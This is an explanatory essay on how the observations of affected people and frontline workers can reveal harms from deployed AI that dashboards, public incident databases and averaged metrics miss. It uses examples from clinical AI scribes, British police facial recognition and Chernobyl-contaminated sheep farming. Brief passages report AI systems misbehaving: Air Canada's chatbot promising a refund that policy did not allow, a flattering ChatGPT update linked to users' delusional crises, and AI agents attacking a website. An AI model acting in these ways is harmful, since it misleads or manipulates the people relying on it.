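# Using affected people's local knowledge to detect harms from deployed AI

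## What does it mean to detect AI harms through the people affected?

Detecting AI harms through the people affected means gathering what people notice when they work with an AI system or live with its decisions, and using it to find where the system is hurting someone in everyday use. Organisations that run AI systems mostly judge them by numbers, such as how often the output was right or how users rated it. Affected people's observations are a separate source of information to use alongside those numbers, because these people see the system's errors case by case, in circumstances they know well.

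In a hypothetical clinic, an AI scribe listens to consultations and drafts the notes for patients' files. The manager's screen shows little change from last month. Doctors sign 96 per cent of drafts unchanged, the average rating is 4.6 out of 5, and no complaints are open. That same morning, a nurse rings a patient who should take a steroid in decreasing doses over three weeks, and finds that the note gives one fixed dose. The nurse has now corrected this mistake three times in a fortnight.

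Every number on the screen may be accurate, but the nurse also knows of three notes that went wrong in the same way, all about a drug whose dose changes over time. The three errors could still be due to chance or to one doctor's habit of mumbling the schedule, but the pattern is plausible. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same example, in which a hospital could learn from its clinicians that an AI scribe tends to make errors when patients must take a medicine on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its staff and pass the finding to the vendor.

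### The basic terms

The manager's screen is a *dashboard*, the set of numerical indicators an operator watches to judge how a deployed system is doing. The *operator* is whoever runs the system, such as the company that built it or a customer like the clinic. *Affected people* are everyone the system's outputs affect, including those who never use it. The patient never opens the scribe but may take the dose written in its note. Dai and colleagues likewise count users' loved ones among the people ChatGPT can affect, and every loan applicant among those a bank's algorithm affects. A *frontline worker* applies, corrects or works under an AI system's outputs, as do the nurse and a caseworker who has to act on a risk score.

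A *report* is one person's account of a specific bad experience with a system, and a *signal* is a pattern in reports strong enough to deserve investigation. Dai and colleagues point out that one bad experience does not by itself imply a fault in the system, but many similar ones may. Even a signal does not establish the cause. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a standing process for finding signals in reports about one named system and acting on those signals.

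For *AI incident*, the usual reference point is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that set out its wording in 2024 in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, repeat the definition in full. An incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be:

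- injury or damage to someone's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* has the same definition except that the system "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms but has not yet done so.

The definition is broad. Because it includes "use", a system can cause an incident while working exactly as its designers intended. "Indirectly" covers harm that passes through a human decision, such as when a nurse gives the wrong dose because the software produced a wrong note. A "series of events" can be a harm that develops slowly and has no single date.

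Under the OECD's wording, the clinic's three notes are hazards because somebody caught the mistakes in time. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue edited by volunteers and researchers, counts near harms as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) gives the database's working definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, and cites Uber's autonomous cars running red lights as a near harm. The database also includes Incident 1374, in which a sepsis alert, purportedly AI-generated, reportedly prompted intravenous fluids for a dialysis patient in February 2026. Fluids can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys cannot clear them, and a clinician stepped in.

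The choice of definition matters because frontline workers spend much of their day correcting errors before anyone gets hurt, so counting only completed harm leaves out much of what they detect. The editors' wider definition suits the subject better, though it also includes events whose harm nobody can confirm.

### What people on the spot know

A nurse can have information that a well-built monitoring system lacks. The usual explanation is *local knowledge*, an idea much older than AI. It means what people know from long experience of a particular place, job or condition, often without writing it down.

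The economist Friedrich Hayek gave this idea its best-known form in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central economic planning. Hayek wrote that much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is scattered among individuals. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will stand vacant for a month. Central statistics cannot convey this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details. An error rate for the clinic's scribe similarly loses the difference between wrong doses and misspelt street names if it counts them together.

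Hayek's remedy for markets was the price system. Prices change when people act on what they know, without anyone having to explain it. The analogy fails here, because a wrong steroid dose doesn't change any price, so the nurse's knowledge reaches others only if the nurse tells someone who listens.

People can find it hard to tell someone what they have noticed. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. An experienced nurse may feel that a note is wrong before finding the wrong line in it, and a form that requires a stated cause will lose that report. With the right prompts, though, people can pass on a good part of what they cannot put into words unaided. In Polanyi's example, police give witnesses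 a collection of pictured noses, mouths and other features, and witnesses who could not have described a face manage to assemble a fair likeness.

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, is a history of governments making people and land "legible" to record-keepers through fixed surnames, standard measures and land registers. Such records have to leave most things out to be useful. Scott argues that they leave out practical know-how, which he calls by the Greek word *mētis*. A captain who can cross an ocean still hands the ship to a local pilot near port, because the pilot knows the harbour's currents and sandbars, which general seamanship doesn't teach. Scott's main example of the damage done by ignoring such knowledge is German scientific forestry, whose managers measured forests by their timber and replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species.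 The first generation of trees grew well, but the second grew worse because the managers had cleared away undergrowth, insects and soil life that the trees needed but the records left out.

All this makes it plausible that affected people know things an operator's records omit, but it does not make any particular complaint correct. Hayek was writing about markets, and Scott chose schemes that had failed. It is also disputed how far experience gives people without formal credentials real competence, a question sociologists discuss under the name lay expertise.

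### What operators watch after release

Most dashboards use the same few indicators. *Accuracy on labelled samples* is how often a sample of the system's outputs matches the answers a person judged correct. For the scribe, a clinician would have to compare notes with recordings, which is slow, so the sample is likely to be small. *Usage* figures count how many people open the system and how often they accept, edit or override its output. *Ratings* are the stars, thumbs and survey answers that users leave. *Automated flags* come from rules or a second model that scan for problems, such as an empty field, a banned phrase or an input unlike anything in the training data.

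A complaint begins as a person's dated account of what happened, but it usually reaches the dashboard as a number, such as tickets opened, tickets closed or average days to close. If the nurse called the vendor three times, the dashboard might show three closed tickets and a good response time. The fact that all three calls were about shrinking doses would be recorded only in the text of the tickets, if someone had typed it in.

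Large developers have other methods. Anthropic's Clio, as Dai and colleagues describe it, groups a batch of conversations with the company's Claude model by similarity and has Claude label the groups, to look for uses that nobody had anticipated. This improves on counting sessions, but it draws on all conversations, not specifically those that somebody flagged as having gone wrong. Some companies pay outsiders who find flaws (a bug bounty) or recruit testers to attack a system (red-teaming). Bounties typically address one flaw at a time, and red-teaming often happens before release and involves selected groups rather than everyone the system will affect.

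### What the public incident collections contain

Three public collections maintained outside the operators try to track what goes wrong with AI. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which was inspired by computer security's shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The OECD runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The third is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent repository. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) gives the latest published size of AIAAIC.

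| Collection | Size | What counts | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to 1828 (mid-November 2026) | Alleged harms and near harms | Press reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures, which editors or members of the public submit |
| OECD monitor | About 19,533 (start of December 2026) | Incidents and hazards | News articles, which language models sort |
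| AIAAIC | More than 1,500 (2024) | Incidents and controversies, including ordinary algorithms and automation | An estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports |

These totals count different things. The OECD's is more than ten times the database's, partly because it includes warnings about the future. Of 17 entries dated 1 December 2026, the monitor labels six as hazards. These include a forecast that superintelligent AI could wipe out asset values and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit, neither of which had harmed anyone.

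The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automated process. A news platform called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor retrieves events with AI-related tags. A small language model filters out apparently irrelevant ones, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. About 1,000 events enter this process each day. The OECD gives two figures for how many come out, about 10 and about 30, and does not reconcile them. It also does not independently verify the articles. Affected people do not enter information at any step, and they appear in the monitor only if a journalist has written about them.

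Anyone may send a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors choose which ones to include. They have been adding incidents faster, with 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, and the numbering rose by another 210 by mid-November. Paeth and colleagues write that the database relies primarily on information already in public, and that the OECD monitor and AIAAIC index similar public reports by other methods. The same harm appearing in all three may therefore be very weak corroboration, since all three entries can come from one newspaper story. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that turns the database's reports into trend data for policymakers, so harms missing from the database are also missing from those trends.

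An incident needs a published account to enter the AI Incident Database. Usually a journalist publishes it, but sometimes a court or the organisation involved does, so "news coverage" is slightly too narrow a name for the filter. Of the five newest reports on the database's front page in mid-November 2026, only one came from a news agency. The others were organisations' own notices: a research group on AI agents that had attacked its website, the Slovenian medical chamber on a faked video of a surgeon, a Japanese city on a self-driving bus that hit a wall, and a New York medical school on patient data that had gone into AI tools without authorisation.

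Searching local news directly can show how much this filter hides. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July describes how reports of manipulated election videos led Atherton, an editor of the database, to search Kosovo's local press, working backwards in time. At least 15 of the quarter's 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, and most had drawn little or no attention abroad. The cluster resulted from this search, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to trends. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) finds some themes gaining coverage and others losing it, which may reflect changes in the harms or in what news editors find interesting.

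Even Kosovo's cases had reached a local newsroom. The collections contain almost nothing about harms that never get that far, as their keepers acknowledge. The OECD's *AI Incidents* calls incidents in the media and academic publications a likely "small subset" of the total, and Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April describes the record as a fraction of an unreported or under-reported reality. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, harms go unreported because companies that develop or deploy AI have little incentive to disclose harm that could damage their finances or reputation, and because the public often fails to report it. Nobody knows how small the fraction is, because there is no full count of harms.

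More reporters would not entirely fix this. Dai and colleagues observe that the entries are typically news events connected with any AI system, so one can do little more with them in bulk than tabulate rough frequencies by type and severity. Their example is an entry on the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. It usefully documents that the police used the system, but gives no instance of the software misidentifying a face. An entry about the clinic's scribe would probably look similar. If a patient fell ill and sued, an editor could log the lawsuit, and a reader would learn that a scribe had allegedly caused harm. Somebody would need the nurse's three notes, and similar notes from other clinics using the same product, to learn that the errors cluster around dose reductions.

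## Why can a dashboard look normal while people are being harmed?

A dashboard shows what the operator chose to count, usually added up over everyone. These counts can miss harm in at least seven ways, even if no one falsifies a number.

British police use of facial recognition illustrates four of the seven. Officers can compare a picture of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software.

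### Averages hide small groups

Suppose a system makes 200,000 decisions a month and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which is 4,000 errors. Then the error rate rises from 2 to 20 per cent for a group of 1,000 people who each receive one decision a month. Errors in that group rise from 20 a month to 200. Nothing changes for anybody else, so total errors rise from 4,000 to 4,180 and the overall error rate from 2.00 to 2.09 per cent.

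The operator probably can't see even that small rise, because someone has to check a decision to learn that it was wrong. If staff audit a random 5,000 decisions a month, they should expect 100 errors before the change and 104.5 after it. But the number of errors in a random sample varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). An audit could easily find 90 or 110 errors in a month when nothing had changed, so nobody would notice an extra 4.5. If staff checked all 200,000 decisions, the standard deviation would be about 63, and the extra 180 errors would stand out, provided nothing else had changed that month.

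The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the test behind the Home Office's summary, found a gap of this kind in the police software. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who had no picture in the test database, so any match was false. The software returns a match only if the similarity score for two faces is above a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, the software returned a false match in 2.7 per cent of these searches. The figure was 9.9 per cent for pictures of Black women, 0.4 per cent for Black men and 0.0 per cent for white men. Only 60 Black women took part, so their figure is uncertain by several percentage points, but the gap between Black women and Black men is much too large to be due to chance.

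The laboratory had deliberately recruited similar numbers from each group. In ordinary use, small groups make up less of the total, so their higher error rates affect the average less. At a looser threshold of 0.7, 34 per cent of the searches returned a false match when the laboratory gave each group equal weight. When it reweighted the results to match the people police actually arrest, the figure fell to 13 per cent, though the software was the same and nobody's risk had gone down. The figure fell because white men, who had the lowest false-match rate, make up about 69 per cent of those arrests, while Black women make up about 1 per cent.

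Averages can hide rare errors as well as small groups. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), on AI systems that carry out tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare, warns of "false confidence" because frequent, easy cases dominate the average, while the risk comes from rare, severe failures. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a medical example of what researchers call *hidden stratification*, in which a model with high overall accuracy consistently misses a rare but aggressive type of cancer.

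### The form has no place for the harm

In early 2021, many people reported that their periods had changed after a COVID-19 vaccination. Some bled more heavily than usual, and some who no longer menstruated started bleeding again. *Measurement of changes to the menstrual cycle*, a review of how trials measure such changes, confirms that the vaccine trials had not collected data on them. The manufacturers therefore could not say whether the changes were a coincidence.

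Lee, Junkins and colleagues (2022) report in *Investigating trends in those who experience menstrual bleeding changes after SARS-CoV-2 vaccination* that vaccine trials typically monitor major adverse events for no more than seven days, and that later follow-up does not ask about periods. In their survey, more than half of the respondents noticed changes later than a week after their first dose, so a seven-day form would have missed those changes even if it had asked about periods.

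Doctors and public health experts told the press that there was "no data" or "no biological mechanism" behind the reports, or that stress was a more likely cause. The data was missing only because nobody had asked. Lee and colleagues think the dismissals made matters worse, because opponents of vaccination were presenting a possible short-term change as a lasting threat to fertility.

People still reported menstrual changes wherever a channel let them describe side effects in their own words. The American reporting system for vaccine side effects does not actively ask about menstruation, yet more than 11,000 people had reported a menstrual problem to it by April 2022, according to *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women’s Health Study*. The British system received more than 50,000 such reports.

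Later research found an effect, but a smaller one than the first figures suggested. In Lee and colleagues' survey of 39,129 vaccinated adults, 42 per cent of those with regular periods reported heavier bleeding. People whose periods had changed had more reason to volunteer for the survey, so this figure is a poor guide to how common the change was. *Menstrual disturbance associated with COVID-19 vaccines* (Dorjee, Sadoff and colleagues, 2025) pooled 17 studies that compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, or with themselves before the vaccine. The risk of a longer cycle was 19 per cent higher after vaccination. The average cycle grew by about a third of a day after the first dose and by 0.6 of a day after the second, and the difference had disappeared by the following cycle.

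The evidence is less settled on heavier bleeding, which Lee and colleagues' respondents reported so often. Dorjee and colleagues found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent that could be due to chance. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, had already judged a causal link at least a reasonable possibility. In its *COVID-19 vaccines safety update* (2022), the EMA's safety committee recommended listing heavy menstrual bleeding as a side effect of the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines, after an assessment that included almost 9,000 reports. The cases were mostly temporary and not serious, and the agency saw no evidence of an effect on fertility. Some of its evidence came from the clinical trials, so a few participants had evidently mentioned heavy bleeding even though no form asked about it.

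AI dashboards can have the same gap. If the categories on the scribe vendor's complaint form are "login", "speed", "formatting" and "other", the nurse's report of wrong doses will end up under "other".

### Nobody sees what happened next

A lender that turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Its dashboard can show how many accepted borrowers defaulted, but not how many applicants the system wrongly refused. Appeals are supposed to fill this gap, but they can only reveal mistakes that applicants contest.

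A dashboard that counts errors only when someone appeals successfully can miss many of them, because most people don't appeal. The health policy organisation KFF reported in 2025 that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private branch of America's public health insurance for older people, had denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. Nobody checked the other 2.8 million denials, and the reversal rate can't be assumed to apply to them, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case. A dashboard that counted only reversed denials as errors would show an error rate just under 10 per cent, whether the unappealed denials were all correct or mostly wrong. KFF's figures include denials made with and without an algorithm, but the arithmetic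 is the same for both.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, cite police documents from late 2025 in which forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. That sounds reassuring, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match. Being stopped can be a harm even without an arrest, and a count of arrests would leave it out. A different system, which uses live cameras in London, misidentified Shaun Thompson, who describes being detained for 30 minutes while trying to prove who he was.

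The Home Office relies on trained officers to check every match and look for other evidence before acting. Police inspectors examined that safeguard and published their findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action. Finding this took an inspection because the count of wrongful arrests would have stayed at zero.

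### The indicator is a proxy, or becomes a target

Operators often can't measure what they care about, so they watch a *proxy*, something easier to count that usually rises and falls with it. The clinic's manager wants accurate notes and watches how many drafts doctors sign unchanged. A doctor who is running late may sign drafts without reading them, and then the proxy improves while the notes get worse.

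A proxy becomes even less reliable when people have a reason to raise it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist writing about the money supply, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

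The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes at about the same time. *Campbell's law* holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was the share of crimes that police clear up. Detectives could raise it by offering burglars leniency for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, whether or not they had committed them. This bargaining made the statistic misleading and also damaged justice.

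In the British police case, forces judged the database software by a proxy, the number of leads it produced. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was biased. The chiefs' national council raised the similarity threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the change the following month.

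The number of leads is a proxy for finding the right person, but it includes leads to the wrong person, so it can rise a lot while the number of correct leads barely changes. Based on the National Physical Laboratory's results, in 1,000 searches, half of them for people in the database, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would raise the number of searches with a match from about 509 to 662. Of the 153 additional leads, about 4 would be to the right person and 149 to somebody else.

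The forces may still have been right to complain. Even with the laboratory's mostly good pictures, a threshold of 0.9 cut the share of true matches found to 92 per cent. The loss could be much greater with blurred camera footage, and some of the missing leads were surely real. The forces would have needed to know how many real and false leads they had lost, and they couldn't work that out from the drop from 56 to 14 per cent.

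### Workers repair the errors

The nurse's three corrections left no trace on the clinic manager's screen, because the doctors had already signed the notes.

Hospitals had this problem long before AI. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson followed 26 nurses in nine hospitals. The nurses kept running into missing supplies and information, and other people's mistakes. They nearly always fixed the immediate problem to carry on caring for patients, and seldom told anyone who could have removed the cause. These fixes help patients in the short run, but they also make a bad system look better than it is. An operator who trusts the figures might cut the staff whose fixes make them look good.

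People can spend a lot of their own money making up for a system's errors. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) counts Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in 1999, as an AI failure, though it was conventional software. Horizon produced false discrepancies in branch accounts, and more than 700 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted because auditors treated its output as true. Many had first paid the supposed shortfalls themselves because the Post Office told them their contracts required it. Each payment made the books balance and removed a sign that the software was faulty.

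### The harm falls on people the operator isn't counting

According to the Home Office, at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person was in the database. This figure excludes searches for people who aren't in the database, and any match in those searches is wrong.

The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match directly affects someone whose custody photograph happens to look similar, not the unknown person in the picture. The person wrongly matched may become a suspect, but they took no part in the search and probably don't know it took place, so they won't submit a rating or complaint. Some of these people should not have been in the database at all, since the inspectors found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted.

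A system's dashboard often covers only its users, because only users have accounts. This leaves out other people the system affects, such as patients whose visits an AI scribe documents or the family of a chatbot user.

### The harm builds up slowly

Most monitoring checks one output at a time or compares this month with last month, and neither method is good at catching gradual change. If a system's error rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a month and an alarm requires a monthly rise of 0.5 points, the rate can climb from 2 to 3.2 per cent over two years without triggering the alarm.

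Accuracy can also stay steady while another aspect of a system's performance gets worse. Bajaj cites Pandey's study of AI agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of their outputs fell to less than a sixth of its original level.

With chatbots, the harm may lie in the whole relationship rather than in any single reply. Dai and colleagues describe Reddit discussions in which people reported severe mental health crises involving "spiritual delusions", apparently caused by ChatGPT. Many of these crises had gone on for weeks, so the flattering ChatGPT update of late April 2025 could not fully explain them. A reviewer who saw only one reply might find it a little too warm and still approve it. The Reddit posts are individual accounts, so they cannot show how common such crises are or how far the chatbot was responsible. But a partner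 or parent who watched someone change over a month has evidence that a score for each message does not contain.

### Can better numbers solve this?

Operators should break their results down by group and add the missing indicators, which often works. In the example of 200,000 decisions, an audit of 5,000 will include about 25 people from the harmed group. Staff would normally find half an error among them on average, and now they should find five. If they tally this group separately and investigate whenever it has three or more errors, they will catch the problem in about nine months out of ten. Doing the same for 200 groups of this size would add two or three false alarms a month, which most organisations could handle.

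But breaking down the results helps reveal the harm only if the breakdown groups the harmed people together. Suppose the operator breaks the results down by region, and the harmed people are spread evenly over ten regions of 20,000 decisions each. Errors in each region rise from 400 to 418, which raises the error rate from 2.00 to 2.09 per cent, so all ten regional charts still look normal.

Real groups cut across categories in the same way. In the police test, a breakdown by sex gives a false-match rate of 3.8 per cent for women, and a breakdown by ethnicity gives 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate for Black women, 9.9 per cent, appears only when the two are combined. Each further characteristic multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer checked cases in each. A breakdown is also possible only if the operator has recorded the characteristic. *Detection and Validation of Hidden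 Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 4 per cent of AI medical devices approved in the United States came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 1 per cent with information on socioeconomic factors.

Software can do part of the search for groups. Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to spot enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, then used a second program to sort the test images into 15 clusters by computed similarity. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups that people had labelled, such as by age, race or type of image, but fell as low as 0.61 across the clusters. One of the worst clusters was associated with pacemakers, which the dataset's labels had not singled out.

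This is evidence against the claim that someone must always name the group in advance, but the program has limits. It needed a correct answer for every X-ray, which many operators lack, and it could not explain all that it found. Two clusters with similar recorded characteristics differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the model caught, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest that clinical experts investigate such cases. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), which proposes stricter statistical tests for medical AI, still treats finding the affected subgroups as an open problem. The clustering program also looks for places where a known kind of error is common, so it would not have revealed the need to ask about periods.

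According to Bajaj, an indicator can be missing because nobody installed an available check or because no signal the system produces could reveal the failure. Air Canada's chatbot is an example of the first. It promised a grieving passenger a refund that the airline's policy did not allow, and an automatic comparison with the policy could have caught the error. In Bajaj's sample of 36 public incidents, 53 per cent came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. The sample is small, and it cannot include failures that nobody has yet found. Most of the failures after release in the dataset could have been caught with a known check, but the right check is much easier to name once someone has discovered the failure.

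Teams that look carefully for harms before release still miss some. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. After release, users found that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The team could have measured this in an afternoon, but its good numbers covered only the biases it had thought of, which did not include religious bias.

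How much better numbers can do therefore depends on the mechanism:

| Why the harm is missing | What better numbers can do | What they still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Averages hide a small group | Reveal it, given enough checked cases | Knowing which characteristic marks the group, or having correct answers for a program to search |
| The form has no place for the harm | Count it once the question exists | Someone noticing the harm first |
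| Nobody sees the outcome | Estimate it by following up a random sample of refused people | Contact with people who have left |
| The indicator is a proxy or a target | Expose the gap through direct checks of real outcomes | Keeping the new measure from becoming a target too |
| Workers repair the errors | Count corrections if workers log them | Workers having the time, and no reason to fear logging them |
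| The harm falls outside the count | Include those people once the operator decides to | Knowing who they are |
| The harm builds up slowly | Show drift against a fixed starting point | Knowing what to follow, and following people as well as outputs |

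## What do the classic cases of lay expertise show?

The best-known evidence for lay expertise, or real competence without formal credentials, comes from disputes in which officials' measurements did not match the experience of the people affected. Sheep farmers in north-west England argued with government scientists after the Chernobyl accident. Residents of Flint, Michigan, argued with officials who called their water safe, and American AIDS activists argued with the doctors who ran drug trials. All three groups were right about something important, though some of the farmers and some later campaigners in Flint were wrong about other things.

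These disputes became famous largely because the people without credentials won at least part of the argument, so the cases can't show how often such alarms are right. Suspected cancer clusters, like the one in Woburn, Massachusetts, are a better guide to that. The famous disputes are more useful for working out what kinds of claim experience can support.

### Sheep and caesium in Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on Britain's uplands. The government said there was no risk to health. On 13 May, the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the fells of Cumbria, the open hills of the Lake District. The limit was 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June, the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks, and similar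 bans followed elsewhere. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that the bans covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep in total, a fifth of the national flock.

The three-week ban was too short because government scientists wrongly expected the lambs to stop eating caesium. Sheep excrete caesium, and once a lamb stops eating it, the level in its body halves about every 12 days. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels would then fall below the limit in a week, and even one at three times the limit would do so within three weeks. But the scientists relied on research into lowland soils, where clay binds caesium so that roots can't take it up. The fells are mostly acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept eating the grass. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and the last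 restrictions ended only on 1 June 2012.

The farmers did not discover this mistake, because caesium is invisible and it took repeated measurements to show that the contamination was lasting. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne (1992) drew on more than 50 interviews with farmers, officials, scientists and others. Some ecologists interviewed said they had known the contamination would last and had told the government, which ignored them. If so, credentialed scientists in a neighbouring field already had the missing knowledge about peat.

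The farmers knew about sheep, grass and the work of running a hill farm. Officials advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley pastures until the caesium fell. Valley grass is so scarce on these farms that, as one farmer put it, the extra animals would have "reduced [it] to a desert in days", which would also have damaged the next year's lambs. One official mentioned straw as a feed, but the farmers had never heard of a sheep that would eat it. Farmers who took the advice to wait found that the caesium had not fallen as promised, and that they had missed the period for selling with compensation.

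The most quoted example is a trial of bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it on hillside plots in different concentrations, fenced sheep into each plot, and compared them with sheep on untreated plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

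The farmers were right that the sheep would lose weight, but it is less certain that they were right about the cause. Wynne mentions in a note that the experimenters acknowledged the weight loss in their own paper and suggested that the bentonite might have caused it. If the sheep on the untreated plots lost as much weight as the others, the fences were probably to blame. Even so, the scientists could have tested the farmers' warning at little expense before fencing in a whole trial.

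Later research supported another of the farmers' complaints, that officials treated all farms alike. "They think a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe," one told the interviewers. *Factors contributing to radiocaesium variability in upland sheep flocks in west Cumbria* (Beresford, Barnett and colleagues, 2007) studied three restricted farms in detail to find out why caesium levels differed so much between sheep in the same flock. The reasons were too specific to each site to apply to other farms.

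### The dispute over Sellafield

Many farmers suspected that the caesium had come from Sellafield, a large nuclear site on the coast, rather than from Chernobyl. The long-lasting contamination lay in a crescent of hills nearby. A reactor fire at Sellafield in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same area, and the authorities had kept a lot about the fire secret.

Government scientists answered by citing the ratio between two forms of caesium in the fallout, which they called a fingerprint. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio shows how old the material is. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, while older material from Sellafield had about ten to one. The scientists said for at least a year that the samples from the fells clearly pointed to Chernobyl. Officials later conceded that only about half the caesium had come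 from there. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

This concession partly vindicated the farmers. They were right that caesium had been on the fells before 1986, and right to ask for earlier measurements. The ministry first sent them a document with only post-Chernobyl data, then sent figures for the coastal lowlands because nobody had measured the fells. But farmers who believed that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were wrong, and the concession leaves open how much of the older half came from Sellafield. One farmer thought the worst spots lay where steam from the plant's cooling towers hit the hillside. This was a guess, though a reasonable one, because hill mist can deposit radioactive material.

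When asked why they doubted the fingerprint, many farmers talked about the secrecy of 1957. Wynne's team first thought they were changing the subject, then realised that this was their answer. The farmers could not check an isotope ratio, but they could judge the experts who reported it, who had just said with equal confidence that Chernobyl would have no effect and then that the ban would last three weeks. A poor record is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but it is not evidence of where the caesium came from.

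Most of these farmers kept their doubts out of media interviews, partly because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield. A survey could easily have recorded them as having no opinion.

### How farmers and inspectors measured together

From August 1986, farmers could sell sheep under a scheme called Mark and Release. Inspectors held a radiation counter against each live animal and marked it with paint if the reading was over the limit. The owner could still sell or move a marked sheep, but nobody could slaughter it until it passed a later test. The scheme saved the farms from overgrazing but reduced their income, because the price of marked sheep collapsed. Lowland farmers bought them, waited for the caesium to clear and sold them at a large profit.

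Farmers gathered the sheep, helped the inspectors and discussed the readings with them. This did not always reassure the farmers. One saw 13 or 14 sheep fail before the inspector retested them and "got them down to three". The readings were uncertain because the counter has to stay pressed against the sheep, which jump about. Officials had not hinted at this uncertainty in their public statements.

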